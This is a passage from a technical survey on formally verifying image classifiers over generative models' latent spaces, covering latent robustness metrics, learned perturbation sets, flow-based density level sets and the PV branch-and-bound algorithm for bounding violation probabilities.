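Both distances are measured outside latent space, one between images and the other between outputs, so rearranging the latent vectors doesn't affect the property. Mislabelled images don't affect it either, because it doesn't use labels. But it doesn't require the network to be right. A classifier that gives every image the same scores satisfies it with k = 0. The property guarantees that a classifier gives two images the same label only if the leading score is far enough ahead. If no score can change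 by more than kr, a lead of more than 2kr is enough.

Two independent draws almost never give images within r of each other. If G preserved distances and had ten latent dimensions, only about seven pairs in a million would lie within distance 1. The pairs that do meet the condition come mostly from regions where images are common, because both draws have to land there. In the two-pixel example, |z| exceeds 2 in 4.6% of single draws, but in only about 0.5% of pairs that nearly coincide. A network that is unstable only on rare images therefore passes more easily than the value of δ suggests. Global robustness doesn't have this bias, because its definition uses a single draw from the prior and all of that vector's neighbours.

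### Latent performance metrics

In *Metrics and Methods for Robustness Evaluation of Neural Networks with Generative Models*, Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis (2020) defined eight metrics based on these ideas. Latent generation accuracy is the share of generated images that the classifier labels correctly, which is global correctness averaged over the classes. Latent reconstruction accuracy is the classifier's accuracy on real images that have been passed through an encoder and then the generator. For a single image, local latent noise accuracy measures how often the label stays the same under random latent noise, and local latent adversarial robustness measures the size of the smallest latent change that alters the label.

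The remaining four metrics extend this last one to the whole distribution. The two "adversarial accuracy" metrics measure the share of images with no failure within a chosen latent distance, and the two "adversarial severity" metrics measure the average distance to the nearest failure. One metric in each pair covers generated images, and the other covers encoded real images. Adversarial accuracy on generated images is close to the probability in global robustness.

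Adding noise to a latent vector tends to make it longer than the vectors the generator saw in training. Buzhinsky and colleagues therefore shrink the result:

$$z' = \frac{z + \eta\,\xi}{\sqrt{1 + \eta^2}}, \qquad \xi \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I).$$

The perturbed vector z′ is formed by shrinking z and adding random noise. If z is a standard Gaussian vector, so is z′, whatever the noise level η. The search for a worst-case change, which replaces the random draw, also starts by shrinking z by the same amount, and then covers a ball around the shortened vector.

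One task was to predict gender from 128 × 128 photographs of faces, with generators that have 511 latent dimensions. The results below are for η = 0.5 and a ball whose radius is about a tenth of the length of a typical latent vector. The pixel distance is a scaled average distance from a real photograph to the nearest misclassified image.

| Classifier | Pixel distance to a failure | Correct on generated faces | No failure found nearby, generated faces | No failure found nearby, real faces |
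|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for one pass only | 0.0037 | 95.9% | 11.0% | 22.7% |
| Ordinary training | 0.0041 | 98.2% | 14.7% | 32.8% |
| Ordinary training, varied images | 0.0033 | 97.5% | 16.0% | 30.5% |
| Trained on noisy images | 0.0143 | 97.1% | 10.7% | 31.5% |
| Varied and noisy images | 0.0135 | 94.9% | 7.7% | 24.3% |

The classifier with ordinary training was right on 98.2% of generated faces, but the search found a nearby failure for all but 14.7% of them. The true share with no nearby failure is probably even lower, since a gradient search can miss failures. Buzhinsky and colleagues report that about half of the smallest latent changes they found at this setting produced visible artefacts in the image, so some of these failures are not the classifier's fault.

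Training on noisy images made classifiers more robust to pixel changes but not to latent changes. It more than tripled the pixel distance to a failure, but the smallest latent changes that caused a failure were about as small as those for the other classifiers. These latent changes altered the pixels more than they did for the other classifiers, so latent steps of equal length can correspond to image changes of different sizes.

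Across the classifiers for faces and for a second set of photographs, latent robustness rose with ordinary accuracy. Buzhinsky and colleagues offer some speculative explanations. The isoperimetric inequality gives another possible one, because it limits the share of latent vectors with safe neighbourhoods, and the limit is higher for a classifier with fewer failures. On handwritten digits, this limit may account for most of the result. The generators there had 64 latent dimensions and the search radius was 2.4. If a classifier is right on 98% of the latent vectors for a digit, at most about 36% of them can be safe throughout a ball of that radius. The reported shares at η = 0.5 are between 38% and 46%. They can exceed 36% because they are averages over digits of unequal difficulty, which raises the limit somewhat, and because they count a vector as safe if the search missed a failure near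 it. The shares are therefore about as high as the accuracy permits, and are weak evidence that one digit classifier is more robust than another.

### One real image and its variations

For a proof about one particular photograph x, the region can be a ball around its encoded latent vector E(x):

$$\forall z : \quad \|z - E(x)\| \leq \varepsilon \Rightarrow f(G(z)) = y,$$

where y is the label that a person gave to x. The weak point is the reconstruction. G(E(x)) resembles x but is seldom identical to it, so the proof may not cover the photograph itself.

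Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, give the photograph to the generator as a second input, so that the generator has to learn only how images change. Training needs pairs (x, x̃), such as the same picture without and with fog. Their model is a conditional VAE, in which a small additional network looks at x and predicts the mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x) of the latent vectors that describe plausible changes to it. The learned perturbation set is

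$$S(x) = \{\, g(\mu(x) + u\,\sigma(x),\, x) : \|u\| \leq \varepsilon \,\}.$$

Wong and Kolter propose two conditions for judging such a set. The "necessary subset" condition requires S(x) to contain some image within a small distance of the real altered image x̃. The "sufficient likelihood" condition requires the model to give x̃ a high enough probability density when u is random. The set of all possible images would satisfy the necessary subset condition perfectly, but verification would again have to cover inputs like television static. Sufficient likelihood discourages this by penalising a model that spreads its probability too widely. Still, neither condition excludes a few absurd images generated from a small part of the ball. These barely affect an average likelihood, but a proof has to cover them too. The two conditions are therefore better suited to training than to verification,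 which also needs S(x) to be free of invalid outputs.

Wong and Kolter prove that a well-trained conditional VAE satisfies both conditions. The main step for the necessary subset condition assumes that the generator's squared error in reproducing x̃, averaged over Gaussian u, is at most s. In any ball that contains a share 1 − α of the Gaussian's probability, some u must then have an error of at most s/(1 − α), since otherwise the errors inside the ball alone would bring the average above s. The rest of the proof corrects for the difference between the encoder's distribution over latent vectors, which is computed from both images, and that of the network given only x. This correction enlarges the ball by at least the square root of twice the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions.

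In the experiment on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, Wong and Kolter trained on 12 kinds of blur, weather and digital corruption. The average divergence was 69.3, so for a typical pair of images the theorem needs a radius of more than 11.8. They tested classifiers at radii of 2.7, 3.9 and 10.2, the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the encoded corruptions. These radii are too small for the theorem to guarantee coverage, and a quarter of the encoded corruptions lie outside even the largest ball. The direct measurements are more encouraging, since the average distance from a real corrupted image to its best match in the set was 0.005, compared with 0.029 to a random member.

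A classifier trained against the worst members of S(x) correctly labelled 90.3% of ordinary corrupted test images. Its accuracy fell to 66.1% when an attack chose the worst corruption it could find within radius 3.9. For a classifier with standard training, accuracy fell from 67.0% to 17.8%. The attack may miss some harmful corruptions, so the share of images that each classifier labels correctly under every corruption within that radius could be lower.

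### Proofs over learned perturbation sets

Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, replaced the attack with a verifier. They used conditional VAEs that end in a layer of sigmoids, one for each pixel value, and kept the true sigmoid instead of approximating it as Toledo and colleagues did. The verifier first encloses each sigmoid between two straight lines. If it finds a counterexample that the real sigmoid would not produce, it adds a bound made of two line segments to exclude it and tries again. With one pair of digit networks, this refinement raised the average radius the verifier could prove from 0.139 to 0.157 and the average time from 8 to 84 seconds.

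Wu and colleagues then took 100 correctly classified test images for each kind of change and counted how many they could prove safe. The radius is in units of the standard deviation σ(x).

| Change to the image | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.2 | Radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| Digits, scale | 95 | 84 | 3 |
| Digits, shear | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| Digits, rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
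| CIFAR-10, blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |
| CIFAR-10, fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

The number of proofs drops sharply for changes that move parts of the image, and much less for changes in brightness or blur. An image without a proof may still be safe, because verifiers can run out of time.

The ball is centred on μ(x), the average change that the model predicts for the image, not on the unchanged image. A proof for shear at radius 0.1 therefore covers digits with approximately the average shear. It does not necessarily cover the upright digit or one with twice the average shear, so "robust to shear" would be too broad a description of the result.

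Training on generated changes made proofs easier. On digits at radius 0.1, Wu and colleagues proved 62.4% of images safe for a classifier with standard training, 73.8% for one trained against pixel attacks, and 86.6% for one trained on images with generated changes. They acknowledge that the guarantee is only as good as the generator. When verification fails, an engineer can inspect the counterexample to decide whether the classifier or the generator is at fault, but a successful proof produces no counterexample, so a generator that makes only easy changes can go unnoticed.

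The shear task became the distribution-shift benchmark of the verification competition. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) and *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) describe the same setup, a ball around the mean change to one fixed digit.

### Moving in a single direction

A ball in latent space mixes every kind of change that the generator has learned. Yuan, Wang and Su (2023), in *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks*, instead move the latent vector along one direction v, chosen to represent one change, such as closing the eyes in a portrait. Their system, GCert, verifies the network on the images

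$$G(z + t\,v), \qquad 0 \leq t \leq t_{\max}.$$

GCert finds suitable directions using the generator's Jacobian J, the matrix that describes how each pixel responds to a tiny change in each latent number. It separates JᵀJ into a main part and noise, then decomposes the main part into perpendicular directions. Yuan and colleagues want these directions to have independence, meaning that moving along one direction changes one attribute and leaves the others alone. They also retrain the generator for continuity, so that the image changes steadily with t, without jumps.

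A verifier can handle a line segment much more easily than a ball. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so it turns a segment into a chain of segments, which a program can compute exactly by finding the values of t where some neuron switches on or off. For the small network from the first section, y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5), y rises from 0 to 0.5 as x goes from 0 to 0.5, then stays there until x reaches 1. The chain therefore has two pieces, and the minimum is exactly 0, whereas interval arithmetic gave a lower bound of −0.5. For networks with N neurons in each of L layers, Yuan and colleagues put the worst-case complexity at (N²)^L for a segment, compared with (2^N)^L for a region. With 100 neurons in each of five layers, that is 10²⁰ instead of about 10¹⁵⁰.

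The chain also shows which part of the segment the classifier gets right. If it is right on 80% of the segment's length and t is uniform, it labels the image correctly with probability 80%, so the violation probability is 20%. In use, some degrees of change may be more common than others, so the actual probability may differ. For rotations and similar geometric changes, Yuan and colleagues report that GCert describes the set of altered images about 60% more tightly than the best earlier method.

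The GCert paper contrasts its method with GenProve, an earlier system that also verifies segments but draws them between the latent vectors of two given images. The user needs both images, for example the same dog standing and lying down. The images along the segment can also change in unintended ways. A face may change gender as it turns, and a segment from an upright image to one rotated by 30° may include an image rotated by 90°.

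Independence and continuity are meant to prevent this, but they are hard to check. The definition of continuity compares latent distances with a distance in meaning between images. Yuan and colleagues call the latter an implicit metric and don't write it down. A verifier can prove that a classifier is right on every image G(z + tv), but whether these images are exactly the rotations up to 30° depends on the retrained generator. GCert also can't cover a change that was absent from the generator's training data. For instance, if all the faces in that data had closed eyes, no latent direction would open them.

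A segment also covers only one change at a time. Separate proofs for rain and rotation don't cover an image with both, which lies on neither segment. In a latent space with two or more dimensions, a segment has probability zero under a Gaussian prior, so even thousands of such proofs wouldn't establish global correctness or global robustness.

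## How much of the distribution a latent region covers

Every proof over a bounded latent region R leaves out part of the latent prior. If R holds a share m of the prior's probability, proving R safe shows that the violation probability is at most 1 − m. This bound is useless when m is small, and in high dimensions m can be tiny even for a region that looks large.

### Boxes and balls

The coordinates of a standard Gaussian vector are independent, so the probability of the box [−c, c]^d is the probability that one coordinate stays within c of zero, raised to the power d:

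$$P_Z\big([-c,c]^d\big) = \big(2\Phi(c) - 1\big)^d.$$

With c = 3, a single coordinate of z lies in [−c, c] with probability 99.73%. The probability that all coordinates do is 99.5% for two coordinates and about 76% for a hundred. A ball of radius c has probability Pr[χ²_d ≤ c²], because the squared length of z follows a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom.

| Latent dimensions | Box, c = 3 | Box, c = 5 | Ball, radius 5 |
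|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.73% | 99.99994% | 99.99994% |
| 2 | 99.5% | 99.9999% | 99.9996% |
| 20 | 94.7% | 99.999% | 80% |
| 100 | 76% | 99.994% | about 1 in 10¹⁵ |
| 512 | 25% | 99.97% | less than 1 in 10²⁰⁰ |

Toledo and colleagues state in their description of the DFV algorithm that a ball of radius 5 covers 99.99994% of the distribution, whatever the number of dimensions. That figure is correct only in one dimension. The ball holds about 80% of the distribution in 20 dimensions and almost none in 100, where a typical latent vector has length 10. The mistake matters little for DFV because the tools search the box around the ball, which holds nearly as much as claimed. But the radius still has to suit the number of dimensions. When Toledo and colleagues varied the radius c of an eight-dimensional box from 0.25 to 4, the share of the prior's probability inside it rose from about two millionths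 to 99.95%, with 15% at c = 1.25.

A box that covers most of the distribution also includes a large volume where latent vectors almost never fall. To hold 99% of a 100-dimensional standard Gaussian, a box [−c, c]¹⁰⁰ needs c = 3.9 and a ball centered at the origin needs radius 11.7. The box has about 10²² times the volume of the ball. Its corners are 39 away from the origin, while random latent vectors nearly always have a length between 8 and 12. The generator is almost never trained on latent vectors near the corners, so its images there may be meaningless, but a proof over the box still has to cover them.

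### Upper density level sets

For a Gaussian, the ball is the smallest region with its probability, because it contains exactly the points where the density is highest. The same idea applies to any distribution with a density p. Its upper density level set at threshold t is

$$L(t) = \{x : p(x) > t\}.$$

The set of points with density above t has the smallest volume of any set with the same probability. Any other such set would have to replace some of these points with points of density t or less, and at lower density it takes more volume to make up the same probability.

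Applied to images instead of latent vectors, this definition suggests a natural precondition for a proof, namely the smallest set of images that holds, say, 99% of the generated distribution. To find it, one needs the density of a generated image. Let G be invertible and take a tiny cube around z. G turns it into a small slanted block whose volume is |det J(z)| times as large, where J(z) is the matrix of G's partial derivatives at z. The cube and the block hold the same probability, so the density changes by the inverse factor:

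$$p_G\big(G(z)\big) = \frac{p_Z(z)}{|\det J(z)|}.$$

This is the change-of-variables formula from the first section, written in terms of the latent variable. The density falls where G stretches space and rises where G compresses it.

The stretching usually makes level sets hard to describe. Let z be a single Gaussian number, and let G leave negative numbers unchanged and multiply positive ones by 3. The latent numbers −1 and 1 both have density 0.242, but their outputs, −1 and 3, have densities 0.242 and 0.081. The outputs with density above 0.1 come from latent numbers between −1.66 and 0.76, an interval that is no longer centred on zero. An image flow has hundreds of dimensions and stretches each of a huge number of regions by a different factor, so its level sets have no simple description in latent space.

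If the stretching factor is the same everywhere, the difficulty disappears. Dividing every density by the same constant doesn't change their order, so the densest images come from the densest latent vectors. G therefore maps a level set of the latent prior onto the level set in image space.

### How VeriFlow obtains a level set of chosen probability

Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner (2024), in *VeriFlow*, designed a flow that has a constant stretching factor and that verifiers for ReLU networks can process. Its main component is the additive coupling layer. The layer splits its input into two parts, a and b, and computes

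$$(a, b) \mapsto (a,\; b + m(a)),$$

where m is an ordinary ReLU network. To invert the layer, one subtracts m(a), so m itself doesn't have to be invertible. The matrix of partial derivatives is triangular with ones on its diagonal, and its determinant is therefore always 1. With two coordinates and m = ReLU, for example, the layer slides each vertical line up by ReLU(a). The square with corners at (0, 0) and (1, 1) becomes a parallelogram, but its area remains 1. Successive layers split the coordinates differently, so that all of them eventually change.

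Coupling layers alone can't change volume, and each one leaves part of its input unchanged. VeriFlow therefore adds layers that multiply the whole vector by an invertible matrix, which mixes the coordinates and scales the volume by a constant. An earlier architecture, LU-Net, follows each such matrix with a leaky ReLU, a function with one slope for negative numbers and another for positive ones. The leaky ReLU would bring back the problem in the example above, so VeriFlow leaves it out.

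The third ingredient is a latent prior made of independent Laplace components, each with density ½e^(−|z|). With ‖z‖₁ for the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates, the log-density of an image x is

$$\log p_G(x) = -\|G^{-1}(x)\|_1 - d\log 2 - \log|\det J|.$$

The last two terms are constants. The inverse flow and the absolute value are both piecewise affine (linear plus a constant on each of finitely many regions), so the log-density is too. A solver for linear arithmetic can therefore handle a condition such as "the density of this image exceeds t". A Gaussian prior would put a squared length in the formula, which such solvers can't process.

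The level sets of this prior are L1 balls, the sets where ‖z‖₁ ≤ r. To get a level set with probability q, one needs the radius r(q) that a random latent vector stays within with probability q. The L1 norm of d unit-scale Laplace components follows a gamma distribution with shape d, so r(q) is a standard quantile, and

$$\text{level set of probability } q \;=\; G\big(\{z : \|z\|_1 \leq r(q)\}\big).$$

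For any invertible G and any latent region R, the set G(R) has exactly the probability that the prior assigns to R, whether or not the determinant is constant. The constant-determinant architecture adds the guarantee that G(R) consists of the densest images, and how useful this is depends on what a high density means.

### Experiments on small digits

Abu Zaid and colleagues shrank the MNIST digits to 10 × 10 pixels, which reduced the latent space from 784 dimensions to 100. They trained one flow per digit, each with three coupling layers of 100 neurons, and tested classifiers with 1 to 15 layers and around 90% accuracy.

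The first test property required the one-layer classifier to be confident whenever it labelled an image 7, and the second required the same for 8. The classifier counted as confident if the chosen digit's score minus a tenth of the sum of the other nine scores exceeded 17. Both properties failed with and without the flow. The counterexamples were noise when the search covered all possible pixel values, but they resembled a 7 and an 8 when it was restricted to the level set of probability 1%. Changing the confidence threshold while keeping the same level set made some of the counterexamples less typical.

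Another test looked for overconfidence on unusual images. The text describes the region as a 9% tail of the distribution, with the outermost 1% removed to keep it bounded, which would be a shell between two L1 balls. The figure's description gives the top 1% instead, so it isn't clear which region the solver searched. The counterexamples found with the flow were odd-looking but recognisable digits that the classifier labelled with high confidence.

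The timing experiments used properties that hold, since a solver can stop early once it finds a counterexample. Each property was that a classifier labels every image from a given part of the 1% level set for the digit 0 as a 0. Marabou searches exhaustively and can return counterexamples, while ERAN propagates an enclosing shape through the network and can prove a property but cannot disprove it. Both finished within seconds for classifiers of every depth, with Marabou up to 70 times slower. Enlarging the latent region made a much bigger difference than adding layers. With the one-layer classifier, Marabou reached its 200-second limit on a region that ERAN proved safe within 20 milliseconds.

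The proofs cover only part of the level set because ERAN's shapes, called zonotopes, can't represent an L1 ball. That part may hold very little probability. With a Laplace prior in 100 dimensions, the L1 ball that holds 1% of the probability has a radius of about 78. The largest box around the origin that fits inside it extends 0.78 in either direction along each coordinate and holds about 3 × 10⁻²⁷ of the probability. The regions in the experiment may have held more, since a zonotope need not be a box. A prior whose level sets are boxes would solve this shape problem, but the team's early trials suggested that such a flow would fit the data less well.

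Even a proof over the entire level set would have covered only 1% of the digits that the flow generates, so the violation probability could still have been as high as 99%. Abu Zaid and colleagues call images from this set "top 1% typical", which can wrongly suggest broad coverage of normal digits.

### Dense but untypical

The 1% level set of the Laplace prior contains 1% of random samples. In two dimensions, it is a small neighbourhood of the origin with an L1 radius of 0.15, while the L1 norm of a random vector averages 2. In 100 dimensions, its radius is 78, and the L1 norm of a random vector averages 100 with a standard deviation of 10. Samples in 100 dimensions almost never fall near the origin, even though the density is highest there. The probability of an L1 norm below 10 is about 10⁻⁶², because the volume of that region is too small for the high density to make up for it.

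The corners of the L1 ball are a more serious problem. At one corner, the first coordinate is 78 and the rest are zero. A point just inside this corner belongs to the 1% level set, so it has a higher density than 99% of random samples. But the largest coordinate of a random sample is usually around 5, and one Laplace coordinate reaches 78 with probability 10⁻³⁴. The flow's training included nothing like this vector, and nothing constrains the image it produces there.

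Abu Zaid and colleagues report that solvers tend to return counterexamples from extreme points of the latent region, and that these points often produce images unlike the data, even when the region is supposed to contain the most typical 1%. To address this, they tried a prior whose L1 norm follows a log-normal distribution with a median of 2.7 in any number of dimensions. With this prior, the corners of the 1% level set are only 0.85 from the origin. They considered it the most promising of several alternatives. On full-size MNIST, it fitted the test images better than the Laplace prior, which did better than the Gaussian.

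The log-normal prior shortens the corner vectors but doesn't make their direction any more common. Under both priors, the probability that one coordinate of a 100-dimensional vector accounts for more than half of its L1 norm is about 10⁻²⁸. The log-normal prior's density drops towards zero at the centre, so the level set is strictly a ball with a tiny hole. The team ignored the hole, which is reasonable because its radius in 100 dimensions is below 10⁻¹⁰, so the region's probability is still known for all practical purposes.

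Removing the centre doesn't exclude the corners either. The typical set contains the points whose log-density is close to the average, and for this Laplace prior it is a shell of vectors with an L1 norm near 100. The corner with a first coordinate of 100 and zeros elsewhere lies in the middle of that shell. More generally, *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* points out that a typicality test can't detect out-of-distribution data whose likelihoods are distributed like those of in-distribution data.

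### Higher likelihood for foreign images

The corner example is a calculation about latent vectors, but the problem also occurs with real photographs. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained flows on one collection of images and measured the likelihood of another under those flows. The figures below are in bits per dimension, the negative base-2 log-likelihood divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower number means a higher likelihood.

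| Flow trained on | Test images of the same kind | Foreign images |
|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 2.96 | 1.83 (handwritten digits) |
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 3.46 | 2.39 (house numbers) |

The flow, trained on CIFAR-10, gives a typical photograph of a house number a density about 2³³⁰⁰ times that of a typical CIFAR-10 photograph. This is a difference of about 3,300 bits over the 3,072 pixel values in an image. Images of a single colour had even higher densities, at 0.59 bits per dimension.

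A constant determinant like VeriFlow's does not necessarily remove this effect, even though the changing volume factor accounted for most of it in the standard flow. When Nalisnick and colleagues replaced the coupling layers with additive ones, which gives the same kind of constant-volume flow as VeriFlow, the house numbers still had the higher likelihood. Their explanation is that the house numbers "sit inside" the other collection. The two have nearly the same average pixel values, but the variance of the house numbers is 11% to 21% lower in each colour channel, which puts them closer to the peak of the density. Accordingly, making any image greyer raised its likelihood.

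They add that a Laplace latent prior would not change the result. Their approximation doesn't quite support this, because it uses the second derivative of the log-density, which for a Laplace density is zero everywhere except at the peak. But the mechanism probably still applies, since low-contrast images should also lie closer to the origin under a Laplace prior. An upper density level set of such a flow would then contain house numbers and plain grey squares along with animals and vehicles, and a verifier could return any of them as a counterexample.

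The flow's samples still resemble its training images rather than house numbers, because smooth images fill a negligible volume despite their high density. Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, found the same pattern in diffusion models. When they steered the sampler towards high density, it produced blank images, cartoon-like drawings or blurred pictures, depending on the noise level at which they steered it. The training data contained no cartoons, and ordinary sampling never returned such images in practice. On a collection of faces, the model's likelihood estimates had a 97% correlation with the amount of information in the image, so the likelihood depended mostly on how simple the picture was. A verifier has to check any of these images in the region it is given, even though a random sampler avoids them.

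### Density depends on the coordinates

A better generator would not fully solve this. In *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, Le Lan and Dinh (2020) argue that density is a poor measure of normality even when the model has learned the data distribution exactly, because density depends on how the data are represented.

For example, suppose a picture has a single pixel whose brightness x is uniform between 0 and 1, so that every brightness has density 1. If the camera stores the square root of x, roughly as many image formats do, the stored value y has density 2y, and bright pictures have the highest density. If the camera stores the square of x instead, the density is 1/(2√y), and dark pictures have the highest density. The pictures and their frequencies are the same in all three cases, but the file format changes which pictures count as "most typical".

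Le Lan and Dinh prove that such changes can be arbitrarily extreme. For a positive density on a convex space and almost any choice of positive scores for the images, some invertible change of coordinates makes each image's density equal its score. They also prove that fixing the distribution in advance doesn't prevent such changes. In two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can swap the densities of a normal point and an abnormal one while leaving the overall distribution exactly as it was.

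An upper density level set is therefore a set of typical images only relative to a particular encoding. An invertible change of encoding preserves the probability of a set of images, so a set that holds 99% of the distribution still holds 99% afterward, even though it may no longer be a level set.

### Using a level set as a precondition

A level set can still be a useful precondition, as long as it isn't treated as a definition of realism. It has an explicit boundary and an exactly known probability under the generated distribution. Anyone with the flow can check whether a photograph belongs to the set by applying G⁻¹ and summing the absolute values of the resulting latent coordinates. The condition is easy to state in a safety requirement and to tighten or relax by changing q. Unrealistic images inside the set can cause false alarms, but they don't invalidate a proof, because the proof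 covers every image in the set.

The share of real images that fall inside a latent set can differ from the set's nominal probability. Abu Zaid and colleagues encoded real digits with their flow and compared the L1 norms with the theoretical distribution. With the Laplace prior, the norms were too widely spread in both directions, so a level set with a nominal probability of 99% would miss more than 1% of real digits. The log-normal prior matched the upper tail better, but neither prior fitted well near the centre.

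Density might also be more meaningful when it is computed on image features instead of pixels. *On Uniformly Scaling Flows* (Abu Zaid, Katzke and colleagues, 2025) applied constant-volume flows to features from a pretrained image network to detect defects in photographs of industrial products. It used features because flows trained on pixels mostly learn generic low-level regularities. On one benchmark, switching to constant-volume flows raised the average detection score of one system from 72.5 to 90.8 out of 100, changed the scores of two others by less than two points, and made all three more consistent between training runs. Verification, however, also requires a way to map back to an image. The paper describes one possible way, which is to place a constant-volume flow in front of a VAE decoder. The level sets are then exact in the decoder's latent space, but not in image space.

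An informative guarantee would also need a much larger level set than the VeriFlow experiments used. To limit the violation probability to 1%, a proof has to cover the 99% level set. For the Laplace prior in 100 dimensions, this increases the L1 radius from 78 to 125 and multiplies the volume of the latent region by about 10²⁰.

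## Computing the violation probability

If a region of latent space is proven safe, the violation probability is at most the prior probability of the space outside that region, but it may be far lower. To get closer to the true value, an algorithm has to determine which latent vectors cause violations and how probable they are. It can split the latent space into pieces to compute guaranteed bounds, or sample latent vectors at random to get an estimate with a known chance of error.

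### A worked example

Let z be drawn from a standard Gaussian, let G(z) = (z, |z|), and let f(x) = x₂ − x₁. An output above 3 counts as a violation. For positive z, the two coordinates are equal and the output is 0. For negative z, the output is −2z, which exceeds 3 when z is below −1.5. The violation probability is Φ(−1.5), or about 6.7%.

The generated points all lie on a V-shaped line in the plane. A uniform distribution over the surrounding box, with x₁ between −3 and 3 and x₂ between 0 and 3, does not reflect this shape. The violations fill a triangle of area 4.5 in the box of area 18, so the violation probability under the uniform distribution is 25%.

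A verifier can approach the correct value by cutting the latent line into intervals and bounding the output on each. Cuts at 0, −1 and −2 give four intervals:

| Latent interval | Prior probability | Output | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 0 | 50% | 0 | safe |
| −1 to 0 | 34.1% | 0 to 2 | safe |
| −2 to −1 | 13.6% | 2 to 4 | undecided |
| below −2 | 2.3% | above 4 | violation |

The violation probability is at least 2.3%, and at most 2.3% + 13.6% = 15.9%. A further cut at −1.5 divides the undecided interval into a safe half and a violating half, and both bounds become 6.7%. (The point −1.5 itself gives exactly 3, but a single point has probability zero.)

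That last cut hit the boundary by luck. With a threshold of 3.1 the boundary would be at −1.55, and repeated halving would never land on it. But each cut leaves only one half undecided, so after ten cuts of the interval from −2 to −1 the bounds would be about 0.01 percentage points apart.

The outputs in the table assume linear bounds, since interval arithmetic would lose the link between the two coordinates.

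### The PV algorithm

Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025), in *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, turn this procedure into a general algorithm called PV. It starts with the whole input space as one box, and with 0 and 1 as the bounds on the violation probability. It then repeats four steps:

1. Select the undecided boxes with the most probability.
2. Compute bounds on the network's output over each of them.
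3. If a whole box violates the property, add its probability to the lower bound. If a whole box satisfies the property, subtract its probability from the upper bound.
4. Split each remaining box in two along one dimension and put the halves back on the list.

PV chooses which dimension to split by trying the possible splits with interval arithmetic, which takes little time, and picking the most promising one. It cuts an unbounded input first at 0, then at 1, 2, 4 and so on in both directions. For a single Gaussian number, these rules produce exactly the cuts of the worked example. Unlike DFV, PV therefore doesn't need to confine the latent vector to a box [−c, c]^d. The far tails stay undecided, and count towards the gap between the bounds, until the algorithm reaches them.

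Both bounds are valid after every round, so a user can stop once the bounds are tight enough. To prove that the violation probability is at most 1%, the upper bound only has to fall to 1%, even if the lower bound is still 0.

PV can also combine several probabilities, which is useful for properties with a precondition. Suppose 20% to 25% of generated images meet the precondition, and 1% to 2% meet it and violate the property. Then between 1/25 = 4% and 2/20 = 10% of the images that meet the precondition violate the property.

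### Why it suits a generator

PV needs the exact probability of every box it decides. For a box of pixel values under the generated distribution there is usually no formula, because one would have to find all the latent vectors whose images fall inside it. For a box of latent vectors under a standard Gaussian prior, the probability is a product of one-dimensional ones:

$$P_Z\big([a_1,b_1]\times\dots\times[a_d,b_d]\big) = \prod_{i=1}^{d}\big(\Phi(b_i)-\Phi(a_i)\big).$$

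VeriFlow's Laplace prior also has independent coordinates, so the same approach works with a different one-dimensional function. It doesn't work for VeriFlow's log-normal prior, whose coordinates depend on each other.

PV already handles one very simple generator, a linear map. The coordinates of a correlated Gaussian vector are not independent, so its box probabilities have no closed formula. Boetius and colleagues therefore write the vector as Ax + μ, where x is a standard Gaussian vector, and place this linear map in front of the network as an extra layer. Replacing the linear map with a trained decoder G gives the composed network f(G(z)). The rest of the algorithm can stay the same, as long as the bounding method supports the decoder's layers.

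The benchmarks of Boetius and colleagues include no trained image generator. *BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) provides a closer test. It runs PV on several networks from the verification competition, including LinearizeNN, a benchmark that joins a runway-image generator to a taxiing controller. PV solved every LinearizeNN task, in 0.08 seconds on average. But the inputs in these experiments were single points with a little Gaussian noise added, so the results give the probability of a violation under small disturbances of one generated scene, not under the whole latent prior. LinearizeNN also has only four inputs, which is very few for an image generator.

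### Runtimes

PV is much faster than earlier tools. FairSquare, a tool for fairness proofs, took a median of 44 seconds on tasks with two or three inputs, compared with 4 seconds for PV. PV also solved four tasks that FairSquare did not finish within the 15-minute limit. Boetius and colleagues also used PV to bound the probability of each possible piece of advice from the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks when two of the five inputs vary slightly. PV took 21 seconds on average. The earlier tool SpaceScanner took 33 minutes on faster hardware, according to its developers.

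The next table shows how the gap between PV's upper and lower bounds, in percentage points, narrows over time. The task is to find the violation rate of each of three ACAS Xu networks for one safety property, with all five inputs distributed uniformly. The exact values come from a tool for the #DNN-verification problem, and its runtimes are those its developers reported.

| Network | Exact rate | Time for exact rate | PV's gap after 10 seconds | After 1 minute | After 1 hour |
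|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,3 | 1.43% | 8 h 46 min | 2.75 | 1.65 | 0.63 |
| 4,9 | 0.15% | 12 h 21 min | 3.31 | 1.55 | 0.21 |
| 5,8 | 2.20% | 4 h 35 min | 3.23 | 1.55 | 0.60 |

Ten seconds are enough to prove that each network's violation rate is below 5%, but tightening the bounds is slow. For network 4,3, running for an hour instead of ten seconds makes the gap between the bounds only 4.4 times narrower.

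### When the bounds are certain, and when they meet

PV is sound as long as the output bounds in step 2 are valid, because it then counts only boxes that it has correctly decided. Boetius and colleagues add that a practical tool must allow for rounding errors when summing the probabilities, which PV doesn't do.

Completeness also requires the output bounds to converge to the true output as a box shrinks, and the algorithm to eventually split every dimension and select every box with positive probability. PV's preferred rule for choosing the dimension doesn't guarantee that every dimension will be split, but a variant that regularly splits the longest side does, and it performs about as well.

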